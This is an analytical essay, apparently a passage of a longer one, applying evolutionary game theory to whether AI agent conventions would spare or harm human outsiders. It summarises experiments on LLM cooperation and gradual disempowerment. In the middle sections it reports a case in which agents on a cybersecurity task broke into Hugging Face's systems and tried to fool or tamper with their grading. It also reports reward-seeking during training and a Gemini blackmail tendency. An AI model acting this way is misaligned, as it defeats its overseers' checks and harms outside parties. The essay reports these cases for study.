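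Governments also need people to pay taxes, so they have reason to keep citizens educated and productive. They need soldiers and police too, who can refuse orders and won't tolerate too much harm to their own communities. Citizens tend to have less influence in states that live off oil revenue and need little tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most revenue comes from AI companies and machines do the policing. Paying everyone an income out of the AI companies' profits would ease poverty, but citizens would then rely for money on a state that no longer depended on them.

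The argument about culture is closest to evolutionary game theory. Harmful ideas can spread among people, but an ideology that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. If AIs could sustain an ideology by themselves, its survival would no longer depend on the people it hurt.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans may be richer than today, but their share of wealth and influence shrinks until they no longer decide where the economy goes. The comfortable retirement that Hanson and Assadi hope for could look like this. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, for example because AIs outbid them for land and energy. This can happen without theft, so a rule against stealing would not protect people who live on wages. They would lose their income as their costs rose, while landowners would gain from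 higher land prices.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that stories of gradual decline include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could correct them. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, and they may do so early. Bank customers who expect a collapse can cause one by withdrawing their money, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause major conflict before the AI arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes uninterrupted decline, though Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect it to become harder over time as companies that profit from replacing people spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. A general strike, which is a serious threat while the economy runs on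 human work, would be a much smaller one after machines took over most of that work.

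## The view that training and institutions decide the outcome

Hanson, Assadi and Hendrycks disagree about a great deal, but all three reason from which conduct would benefit AIs. On a third view, this leaves out the most important step, which is determining what an AI agent treats as a gain and which actions are open to it. People determine much of both by training the agents and writing the rules under which they deal with one another. An evolutionary model takes both as given and derives the agents' conduct from them.

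### Values that come with the model

According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behavior when that thing is under threat. Language models don't eat or grow old, so their stakes have to come from prompts and training. A prompt might instruct a model to collect as many points as possible. Training also creates stakes, first through human writing, which records how people conform and compete, and then through answers that developers reward. In the paper's example, an agent that buys supplies for a firm has instructions to "get a good deal", but its training inclines it to help the supplier's agent as well. Nobody has put a number on either aim, so the payoff table for a market of such agents can't be written down.

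Models seem to acquire a stake in agreeing with a group through training. In an experiment the paper discusses, Zhu and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and asked them again after showing it a list of invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the wrong answer, although the invented participants could not reward or punish it. Training models to follow instructions sharply reduced this switching in two model families, which suggests that developers can weaken a stake that models pick up from human text.

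Models can also behave differently when the payoffs are the same. In a game that Vallinder and Hughes designed, twelve agents running the same model decided over twelve rounds how much to give one another. The better-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o, while groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. Runs of the same model also varied, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the payoff rules don't.

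In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) made the more optimistic claim that free interaction moves agents towards prosocial norms. They let ten agents running Claude 2.1 invite one another to chat for 30 rounds, with no assigned roles or goals. Some of the agents then played a game in pairs. Each player received $100 and could put any part of it into a pot, which grew by 30% before the two split it equally. A dollar in the pot returned only 65 cents to the player who gave it, so a player interested only in its own money would give nothing.

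Agents with no earlier conversations gave $72.50 on average. In a group of ten, two agents that had often talked to each other gave $87.80, and two that had never talked to each other gave $97. After meeting a player that gave nothing, the agents with no earlier conversations cut their contributions to $34. An agent from the group cut its contributions much less, from $100 to an average of $79.75 in one series of games and $86.75 in another.

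These results are better evidence for the influence of training than of conversation. Agents that had never met anyone still gave almost three quarters of their money, and Lai and colleagues noticed that the models had a trained bias towards positive, even sycophantic, talk. Trust between acquaintances can't be the whole explanation, since the two strangers gave more than the two regular partners. The game also had no outsiders, because everyone who could lose from a low contribution was a player. The generosity may therefore not extend to outsiders, and only direct tests of how models treat humans can show whether it does.

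### Rules that people can design

This view also holds that institutions help decide the outcome. Firms that trade shares by computer compete to react to price changes a few thousandths of a second before their rivals. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links later cut it to 8.5. The fastest firm takes the profit, so a firm that holds back loses out. According to research by Budish and colleagues, cited in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, the race exists because exchanges process orders continuously. If exchanges instead collected orders and settled them in frequent batches, the race would disappear without any change to the traders' values.

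A rule can protect outsiders in the same way. In the earlier game between careful and careless agents, a careless agent always earns 3, and careful agents earn more than that only when they make up more than 75% of all agents. Suppose a court makes every careless agent's operator pay the website's owner 2. Careless agents then earn 1, and careful agents earn more when they make up more than 25%. If the payment is above 3, careful agents always earn more, and the careless convention cannot last. The owner's loss now affects which conduct spreads, so the owner is now an insider. But this works only if someone can trace the damage to the agent and make its operator pay.

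Designers can also change the mix of agents. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose a research program on societies of humans and AI agents. It covers cooperation in mixed populations, the culture that AI systems produce and filter, the effect of language on people's choices, what people delegate to machines, how humans and AIs form judgments, and how AI companies and regulators respond to each other. In some early work with very simple agents, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped networks of people coordinate, and a few players that always cooperated kept cooperation going among people who might otherwise have stopped.

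In the careful–careless game, a small share of permanently careful agents can be enough to make care spread, depending on how many of the others are already careful. If 70% of agents are careful, care dies out. If a developer then makes 20% of all agents permanently careful, and 70% of the others are still careful, the careful share rises to 76%, which is just enough for care to spread. If all the others start out careless, the same 20% change nothing. A company could also make care die out by making agents permanently careless. If 20% of all agents are permanently careless and 90% of the others are careful, the careful share is only 72%, and care dies out. Han and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although a single company may own many of them and coordinate what they do.

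### Four processes that act as selection

Evolutionary predictions also depend on which processes make some behaviors more common. AI systems are subject to at least four such processes, which serve different people's interests.

The first is training by developers. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The replicator equation describes this process quite well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a version of it to predict how training would change a model, based on how common each behavior was beforehand and how much better than average it scored. The report fitted one constant to a single run and compared the predictions with the results of 318 runs.

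Training also spreads traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how this happens. For traits that are visible in a model's answers, it is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly an answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a data-collecting agent's runs are careless with websites, and the developer rewards only speed. Careless runs finish sooner, so a training step makes each one 10% more likely and each careful run 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so the careless share rises from 50% to 55%.

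Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions. The prompts included a hint, which was sometimes wrong, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change in how strongly wrong hints influenced the model.

Training therefore serves developers' interests as measured by their scoring, and an outsider's loss counts only if it lowers the score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause. One trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward instead of doing the task. A reward-seeking agent might spare outsiders only where it expected the grader to check. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics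 of RL*, more varied training makes this trait more likely. Apollo Research and OpenAI had earlier found that reward-seeking increased during the training of an OpenAI model, but vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) did not find the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

The second process is adoption. People and companies keep the agents that serve them and drop the others, so it favors whoever chooses and pays for them. The woman who bought a lamp had some influence of this kind over the shops' pricing software, but none over the crawler that knocked her code-hosting site offline. The crawler's customers might switch to a less disruptive one if they cared about her or were liable for the damage.

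Agents also imitate one another. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, new agents learned from the survivors, and the experimenters' scoring determined who survived, so this kind of imitation serves whoever sets the scoring. On DseWiki, agents mostly copied whatever they saw, which does not necessarily serve anyone's interests, including their own.

Finally, an agent can learn within a conversation, with no change to the model. Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24 and had each agent choose a name from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the two names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, yet the whole group settled on one name. The agents were pursuing the goal in their prompt, so this kind of learning mainly serves whoever writes the prompt, within limits set by training. An outsider can influence it only by getting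 a complaint into the text the agent reads. What the agent learns disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent writes it down for others or a developer trains on the record.

### Whether competition would wear trained values down

The most serious objection to the third view is Hendrycks's argument that agents with fewer scruples tend to earn more. If he is right, competition may undo developers' efforts to give agents scruples.

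*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) begins with a case from the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task, each in an isolated computing environment. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They also recorded refusals, and cases in which agents helped others with no benefit to themselves. The case doesn't show how the agents acquired either kind of behavior, but whatever restraint they had did not protect Hugging Face.

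Brennan, Lo and Zhao then build a model in which copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only copies that make the choice their environment rewards produce new copies. If the environment rewards only the task, a family in which 5% of copies follow the rule each generation shrinks by 5% per generation relative to a family in which none do. If the two families start at the same size, the first is about 8% as large as the second after 50 generations.

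The result changes if the environment sometimes rewards good conduct. Suppose it rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, and all copies face the same conditions at the same time. A family whose copies always do the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. In the long run, the fastest-growing family has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. Ruthless agents therefore don't always win, but the fastest-growing family shows no care for outsiders if nobody ever rewards such care.

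How long trained values last depends on how an agent weighs new experience against old. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that counts which choices have brought rewards and chooses in roughly the same proportions. An agent rewarded 90 times for good conduct and 10 times for the task breaks the rule 10% of the time. After 20 further rewards, all for the task, it breaks the rule 25% of the time, and after 80, half the time. With ten times as much early experience, it would take 800 such rewards to reach an even split. An agent that remembers only its last 50 rewards would forget its earlier lessons entirely after 50 rewards for the task. A built-in prohibition would not wear away like this, but the agent couldn't correct it if it turned out to be mistaken. Experiments with small neural networks also suggest that memory matters, though these networks are far simpler than language models.

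Defenders of the third view can reply that AI models spread through human choices rather than by breeding. Developers decide what to train and copy, users decide what to run, and both can reward good conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The models also improved on several tests of alignment, meaning how well their conduct fits what people intend. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

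Developers' control is also imperfect. Companies often train a new model on answers written by an older one, the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing some sets of prompts from the training data did not get rid of the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. Bad traits can therefore get past a developer's filters, although a well-behaved teacher can also pass on good ones.

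A developer with complete control over its models could train its agents to refuse jobs that harm outsiders, but customers could still take those jobs to a competitor. A law requiring every developer's agents to refuse them would remove the competitor's advantage, as long as customers couldn't reach a developer outside the law's jurisdiction.

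## Which conventions win, and whether harm to outsiders affects the result

The game between careful and careless agents has two conventions, and under the replicator equation, which one the agents reach depends on where they start. Nobody knows where AI agents will start, so this doesn't help much in predicting what they will do. Two 1993 papers in *Econometrica*, an economics journal, made a sharper prediction by allowing for agents' mistakes.

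*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population of fixed size with two possible conventions. Agents tend to switch to the convention that is doing better, much as in the replicator equation, but they sometimes switch at random by mistake. A single mistake usually dies out, but occasionally enough agents make one at the same time to tip everyone into the other convention. Because mistakes never stop, neither convention lasts forever. The population spends most of its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave, and increasingly so as mistakes become rarer. Economists call a convention stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

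### Counting mistakes

Suppose 20 agents play the game in random pairs. A careful agent earns 4 with a careful partner and 0 with a careless one, and a careless agent always earns 3. If all 20 start out careful, at least five must become careless by mistake before the others do better by switching. After five mistakes, each of the 15 remaining careful agents has 14 careful agents among its 19 possible partners, so it earns 2.95 on average, just less than a careless agent. Careful agents then begin to switch, and each switch further lowers the average earnings of those that remain careful.

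Returning to care is much harder. If all 20 agents are careless, 16 of them have to turn careful at the same time before being careful earns more than being careless. With only 15, each careful agent would again have 14 careful partners out of 19 and earn 2.95.

When mistakes are rare, 5 simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than 16. Suppose each agent slips 1% of the time, and stray mistakes do not carry over to the next round. Five or more of 20 careful agents then slip together about once in 730,000 rounds, compared with about once in 2 × 10²⁸ rounds for 16 or more of 20 careless agents.

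The careless convention therefore wins in the long run, even though it gives each agent 3 instead of 4. Game theorists call the careful convention payoff-dominant because it gives every player more. They call the careless one risk-dominant because it has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to be careful or careless (3, compared with 2 for care). In the model of Mailath and colleagues, the risk-dominant convention wins in symmetric games with two choices and two conventions like these, as long as the population is not tiny.

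Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar result with agents that know less. Each looks at an incomplete record of what others have done, chooses the best reply to it and occasionally makes a mistake. An agent that looks at ten past choices will be careful only if at least eight of them were careful, so three careless choices are enough to make it careless. Later agents may happen to draw the same records, so a handful of mistakes can spread. In this model, how much of the past each agent looks at matters more than the size of the population. This is closer to the situation of a language model agent that reads a page of earlier messages before it acts.

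### Raising the outsider's loss

These calculations, like the replicator equation, leave out the website owner's loss. It takes five mistakes to undo the careful convention and 16 to undo the careless one, whether a careless pair makes the owner lose 10 or 1,000.

The owner could just as easily be lucky. Suppose a new tool lets a careful agent save part of its work when its partner is careless, so that it earns 2.5 instead of 0. Being careful is now the better choice when more than a third of the other agents are careful. It takes 13 mistakes to undo the careful convention and only eight to undo the careless one, so the careful convention wins in the long run. This protects the website, even if the tool's builder never considered websites.

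Things change when harming the owner pays. Let each careless agent also take an amount r from the owner, whoever its partner is, so that it earns 3 + r. Care then pays only if

4p > 3 + r

where p is the share of careful agents among those an agent might meet. For a population of 20, this gives the following results.

| Amount taken (r) | Share of careful agents above which care pays | Mistakes that undo the careful convention | Mistakes that undo the careless convention |
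|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 5 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 81% | 4 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 3 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 100% | none needed | no number is enough |

At r = 1, an agent that turns careless while everyone else is careful still earns 4. The careful convention is then no longer a strict equilibrium, meaning one in which anyone who departs alone does worse. If one agent does turn careless, the others earn more by doing the same. Above r = 1, an agent earns more by being careless whatever the others do.

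Smaller amounts matter too. With mistakes at 1%, the careful convention lasts about 730,000 rounds on average when r is 0, but only about 1,000 when r is 0.5. (A fine on careless agents works like a negative r and pushes the numbers the other way.)

Harm to outsiders has no direct effect on this kind of selection, which neither protects them nor favors agents that hurt them for no gain. If harming the owner took even a little effort, agents that did it would earn less and lose followers. Those who expect AI norms to leave humans out are right that human losses carry no weight of their own, but that alone does not make the norms hostile to humans. Hostile norms require something that AIs can gain at humans' expense, though the gain can be far smaller than the loss. In the table, a gain of 1 to each careless agent decides the outcome whether the owner loses 10 or 1,000.

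This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that harming an outsider has no effect on how other insiders treat an agent. Hanson and Assadi disagree, because they expect an AI that robs humans to alarm its peers, which would make r smaller or negative. The second is that agents respond only to their own payoffs. An agent trained to refuse to harm websites will stay careful even when care doesn't increase its payoff, and enough such agents can change the outcome for everyone.

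### Limits of the long-run prediction

Stochastic stability describes the long run, which can be too long to matter. In a population of 200, undoing the careful convention takes 50 simultaneous mistakes. If each agent makes a mistake 1% of the time, that happens about once in 10⁵³ rounds. A large population that starts out careful, and in which any agent may meet any other, will therefore stay careful for any period that people could care about. Its starting point predicts its convention better than stochastic stability does.

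Mistakes spread faster when agents deal only with a few neighbors. In a ring of 2,000 agents, for example, each agent might deal only with the one on either side. If two adjacent agents turn careless, each of their outer neighbors has one careful partner and one careless one. That neighbor now earns an average of 2 by being careful and 3 by being careless, so it turns careless, and so does the next. With mistakes at 1%, two adjacent agents make a mistake in the same round about every five or six rounds, and carelessness then reaches everyone within 1,000 rounds. A block of careful agents in a careless ring shrinks from both ends in the same way. Local contact doesn't change which convention wins in this game, but it makes that convention take over much sooner.

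Other changes reverse the result. Suppose that agents copy whoever earned the most in the last round, instead of comparing averages. In a careless population of 20, two agents that turn careful and happen to meet earn 4, more than anyone else, and everyone copies them. Undoing the careful convention takes at least ten mistakes, because no careful pair can be left. The careful convention wins because two mistakes are enough to establish it. An AI developer might train its next model only on the runs that scored best, which resembles copying the top earner, or might compare the average results of two kinds of agent. In this game, the first method favors care and the second favors carelessness.

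Care also wins if agents can choose where to play. If a few careful agents start on a new platform and earn 4 there, careless agents elsewhere can do better by joining them and adopting their conduct, so the change doesn't depend on 16 mistakes. Talking could have a similar effect. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that the standard method can give unrealistic results in games where groups of players can act together. If sixteen careless agents agreed to become careful, each would immediately earn 3.16 instead of 3. Language model agents can talk, and copies of one model might make the same choice without talking.

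The agents' attitude to risk matters as well. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyzes a game whose two conventions pay 4 and 3, where the one that pays 3 gives better protection against a partner's worst choice. Sufficiently risk-averse agents end up in the safer convention, and sufficiently risk-seeking ones in the convention that pays more. In the standard entropic formula, an agent values an uncertain payoff π at

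(1/β) ln E[exp(βπ)]

where E is the average over possible partners and β is positive for an agent that likes risk and negative for one that dislikes it. In the game between careful and careless agents, β = 1 lowers the share at which care starts to pay from 75% to about 36%, and β = −1 raises it to about 97%. An agent that is cautious about its own earnings is therefore more likely to be careless with the website.

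These exceptions favor the convention that gives insiders the higher payoff. They protect the website owner in this game only because that convention is care. If harming the website were instead the conduct that needed a partner's cooperation and had a payoff of 4, communication, free movement and copying the agent with the highest payoff would all help the harmful convention.

### Naming games

These models assume simple agents that respond to what they have seen, and language models may not behave that way. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies language model agents in the stag hunt, a game of the same type as the careful–careless one, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for something smaller alone. The paper notes that the theories are useful for comparison but don't establish that language models form beliefs the way the theories assume.

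The best-known experiments test a simpler case, in which every convention earns agents the same reward. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports the game described earlier, in which 24 agents settled on one name out of ten. With three of the four models tested, the agents shared a name by round 15. Groups of 200 also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did groups choosing from 26 names.

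Some names won much more often than others, even though agents earned the same reward whichever name they agreed on. The favorites differed from model to model. This was partly because single agents already had preferences. For example, when the list included the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose "A" from the start. But favorites also appeared where single agents had shown no preference.

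Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a game with only two names, Q and M, played by agents running Llama 3.1. On their first turn, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. After a match they nearly always kept the name, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. By the third turn they chose M about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. From then on agents met M more often, matched on it more often and kept it more often, until M usually won, a result that a developer testing one agent at a time would have missed.

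A convention can therefore win because of a quirk in a model, even without a higher payoff. This supports the view that training matters, but not that developers control the result, since no one intended Llama to prefer M.

The experimenters also tried to overturn conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the rival name. If agents made the best reply to the current population, committed agents would have to make up about half of it, whichever name they promoted. The share actually needed ranged from 2% for one name in groups running Llama 3 to 67% in groups running Llama 2. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25%. Groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes dropped the weaker name without any committed agents. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current agents. But the spread between models suggests that a tipping point measured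 in one model can't be applied to another.

### Who meets whom

In these games any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents on networks of different shapes. The simulation used records of how four models respond to each possible memory of five rounds, because querying a live model for every choice would have cost too much. The agents had to agree on one of two words, such as "she" or "he", from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

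The shape of the network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair in which every run reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With the pair "he" and "she", when any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more agents. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The model and payoffs were the same in both cases, so the pattern of contact alone reversed the result.

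Which agents met each other also affected whether a convention formed at all. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement when everyone could meet everyone, but always did when each had four fixed partners. When the partners were reshuffled before every meeting, agreement disappeared again. Agents that keep meeting the same few partners can apparently reach agreements that a large, freely mixing group can't.

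Committed agents had the most influence in well-connected positions. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the positions with the most partners, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the positions with the fewest. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in fully mixed populations, which fits the example of the ring. Llama was an exception, because its stronger conventions were harder to overturn on networks. A company that runs the busiest agents in a market could therefore have far more influence on the market's conventions than you would expect from the number of its agents, whether it wants to protect outsiders or exploit them.

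Agents may follow a majority even when agreement earns them nothing. De Marzo and colleagues showed agents which of two meaningless options each of the others currently held, then asked them to choose again. They offered no reward and did not tell the agents to agree. Most of the ten models tended to take the more popular option (Öz 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The largest group likely to reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest tested.

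Conformity of this kind would change the prediction for the careful–careless game. If each agent copies whatever more than half of the others do, it takes about ten mistakes among 20 agents to undo either convention. Carelessness then loses its advantage, and which convention wins depends on how the agents start. But the experiment had no payoffs, and it remains unclear how far agents would follow a majority when doing so lowered their payoffs.

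### When success decides who gets copied

In naming games, agents learn within a run, but different kinds of agent do not compete. Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 game, in which new agents learned from the survivors, was an early attempt to add such competition. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* notes that this work used small populations playing in pairs. Reputation can support cooperation in that setting, but it is harder to use in larger groups.

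The same paper extends the idea to 512 simulated users, each with an AI assistant. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited, then turned the strategies into code. After each generation, users compared their earnings with those of a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's model and instructions if the peer had earned more. The games were a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot; a collective risk game, in which enough players have to contribute to prevent a disaster; and a shared resource that players can exhaust. The table shows total welfare after 2,000 generations, from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

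| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the pot doubles before the players split it equally. A player who puts in 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative players by chance, and others copy them because they do well. This almost never happens in groups of 64. At that size, selfish strategies made up over 80% of the final population in all three games.

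Unlike in the careful–careless game, a selfish player in these games can gain at the others' expense even when everyone else cooperates. These games also have no outsiders. Still, they show that selection by payoff can ruin the insiders themselves, so a convention's survival doesn't show that it is good for anyone. The result depends on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, and real users might switch less readily than the simulated ones. The strategies also couldn't change once written.

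A larger population can have the opposite effect from a larger group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had language models play a collective risk game and calculated which model would be favored by selection through imitation. When all the competitors played in a single group, selection favored Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. In one version of the game, groups chosen by selection reached their target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups chosen at random. In populations of more than seven or eight agents, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk of disaster was moderate or high. This result did not hold when selection was weak or when one of the candidate models was missing.

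An agent spreads by doing better than its competitors, even if it makes itself worse off in the process. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit to make each of the other members of its group lose 3. If they are its only competitors, it ends up 2 units ahead of them. In a large population, most competitors are in other groups and lose nothing, so the agent falls 1 unit behind them. Outsiders are safer than insiders in this respect because they aren't competitors, so their losses give the agent no advantage. An agent that gives up 1 unit to harm an outsider falls behind all its competitors, however few there are.

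### Whether the models recite what they have read

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the naming-game results might reflect the large amount of game theory in the models' training data. They gave 14 models the original instructions and asked each one, ten times, whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match and how the game would end. Most recognized a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that players would settle on one option. An observer could not distinguish agents that conform because they learned in training how such games end from agents that develop a convention themselves.

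Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the game's code makes agents keep the name they most recently matched on, which makes later matches on that name more likely. On this view, agreement is partly built into the software.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that keeping the last successful name is standard in this type of experiment and doesn't guarantee agreement across a group. Different pairs match on different names at first, so the group would stay divided if each agent stuck to its first success, as the models recommended when asked. The models also seemed unaware that they were in a group. When the experimenters asked the models whether they faced one player or a whole population, every model always answered that it faced one player.

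Their strongest evidence is which name won. An agent could know that players in such games usually agree without knowing to agree on M. That knowledge also doesn't explain why a committed minority could overturn an agreed name, since the textbook advice at that point is to keep it. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established name without being pushed to, when a model reciting the theory should have kept it.

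This answers the claim that the models were just reproducing a known outcome. Their rule of repeating what worked and switching after a failure could still easily come from their training data, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that it may. The origin of a habit matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do than whether the habit also appears outside textbook games. The agents on DseWiki suggest that it can, since they settled on shared labels while answering questions about public statistics, without a payoff table.

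The objection is more serious for games about cooperation, because many have a well-known right answer or human result. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, most models' responses cited published research as the basis for their choices. An agent that cooperates in such a game may be repeating what it learned about experiments, and it might act differently when buying supplies for a firm.

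One remedy is to hide the payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents fish in a lake with a limited stock. They did not tell the agents how their actions led to rewards, so the agents had to work this out from their catches and from how others were doing. Agents could punish one another at some loss to themselves, and each round they proposed and voted on a shared rule. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

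When fish bred quickly, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while those running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, and the mix of selfish and altruistic starting attitudes accounted for 2%. When fish bred slowly, the model accounted for 6%, and the effect of the starting mix was too small to distinguish from chance.

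Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the setup to see what helped groups last. Groups that could neither learn from successful peers nor vote on a rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and those that could learn from successful peers but not vote lasted 17.6. The average over all versions was 21. Groups that started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds when they could vote on a rule but could not see how their peers were doing. Copying successful peers may have hurt groups that started out selfish, because the agent with the biggest catch in a round is often the one using up the lake.

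## Whether harming an outsider costs an agent its standing

The calculations about mistakes and payoffs assumed that agents would not treat another agent differently for harming an outsider. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that assumption, while Hanson and Assadi reject it. Game theory shows what the answer depends on but doesn't settle who is right.

### Threats that can sustain almost anything

Suppose two agents trade every day, each earns 1 a day from it, and each values each day's earnings at 90% of the previous day's. Future trade is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9. If each agent will stop trading for good once the other breaks a certain rule, neither will break it for a gain of less than 9. The threat is believable because an agent that expects its partner to refuse to trade loses nothing by refusing too. The rule could be to deliver what was promised, to write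 every message in capital letters, to leave small websites alone, or to overload them.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* explains that, if players care enough about the future, any outcome they might agree on in an enforceable contract can also be an equilibrium when they play the same game repeatedly. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not which of the many possible equilibria a society will reach.

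In a large group, punishers benefit everyone, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled a solution in which punishers also punish those who fail to punish. As Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) summarize in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, punishment could then stabilize cooperation or any other behavior.

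Suppose an agent loses 2 points by following a rule and 5 points in punishment if it breaks the rule. An agent loses 1 point by punishing another, but it loses 5 if it fails to punish. Every agent then does best to follow the rule and to punish. None of these numbers depends on whether the rule helps anybody, so the same punishments would sustain a rule to rob outsiders as well as a rule to spare them.

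Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people punish non-punishers. In their simulations, agents punished free riders only some of the time, and a punished free rider later cooperated whenever the agent that had punished it was present. Punishers then gained more than they lost by punishing, and cooperation evolved even in sizeable groups. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) reports consistent evidence from an earlier experiment with people. It compared the theory that punishment and reputation serve people's own gains from exchange with the theory that they maintain group norms. Wherever the two theories made different predictions, people behaved as the first theory predicted.

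If agents punish in order to get better treatment for themselves, they have little reason to punish a peer for damaging an outsider's website. Bowles and Gintis argue instead, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, that many people will punish norm violators even at a loss to themselves. Language models may have picked up this habit from human writing. But the norms Bowles and Gintis have in mind benefit the group, so an agent with this habit might still ignore harm to outsiders.

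If punishment can stabilize many different norms, something else must determine which ones survive. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) think much of this selection comes from competition between groups. One of their examples is the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer marriage customs held together larger tribes, which could field larger forces, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. Selection of this kind favors norms that help the group that has them, and gives no reason to expect norms that help anyone else.

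### Reputation and the rules for judging it

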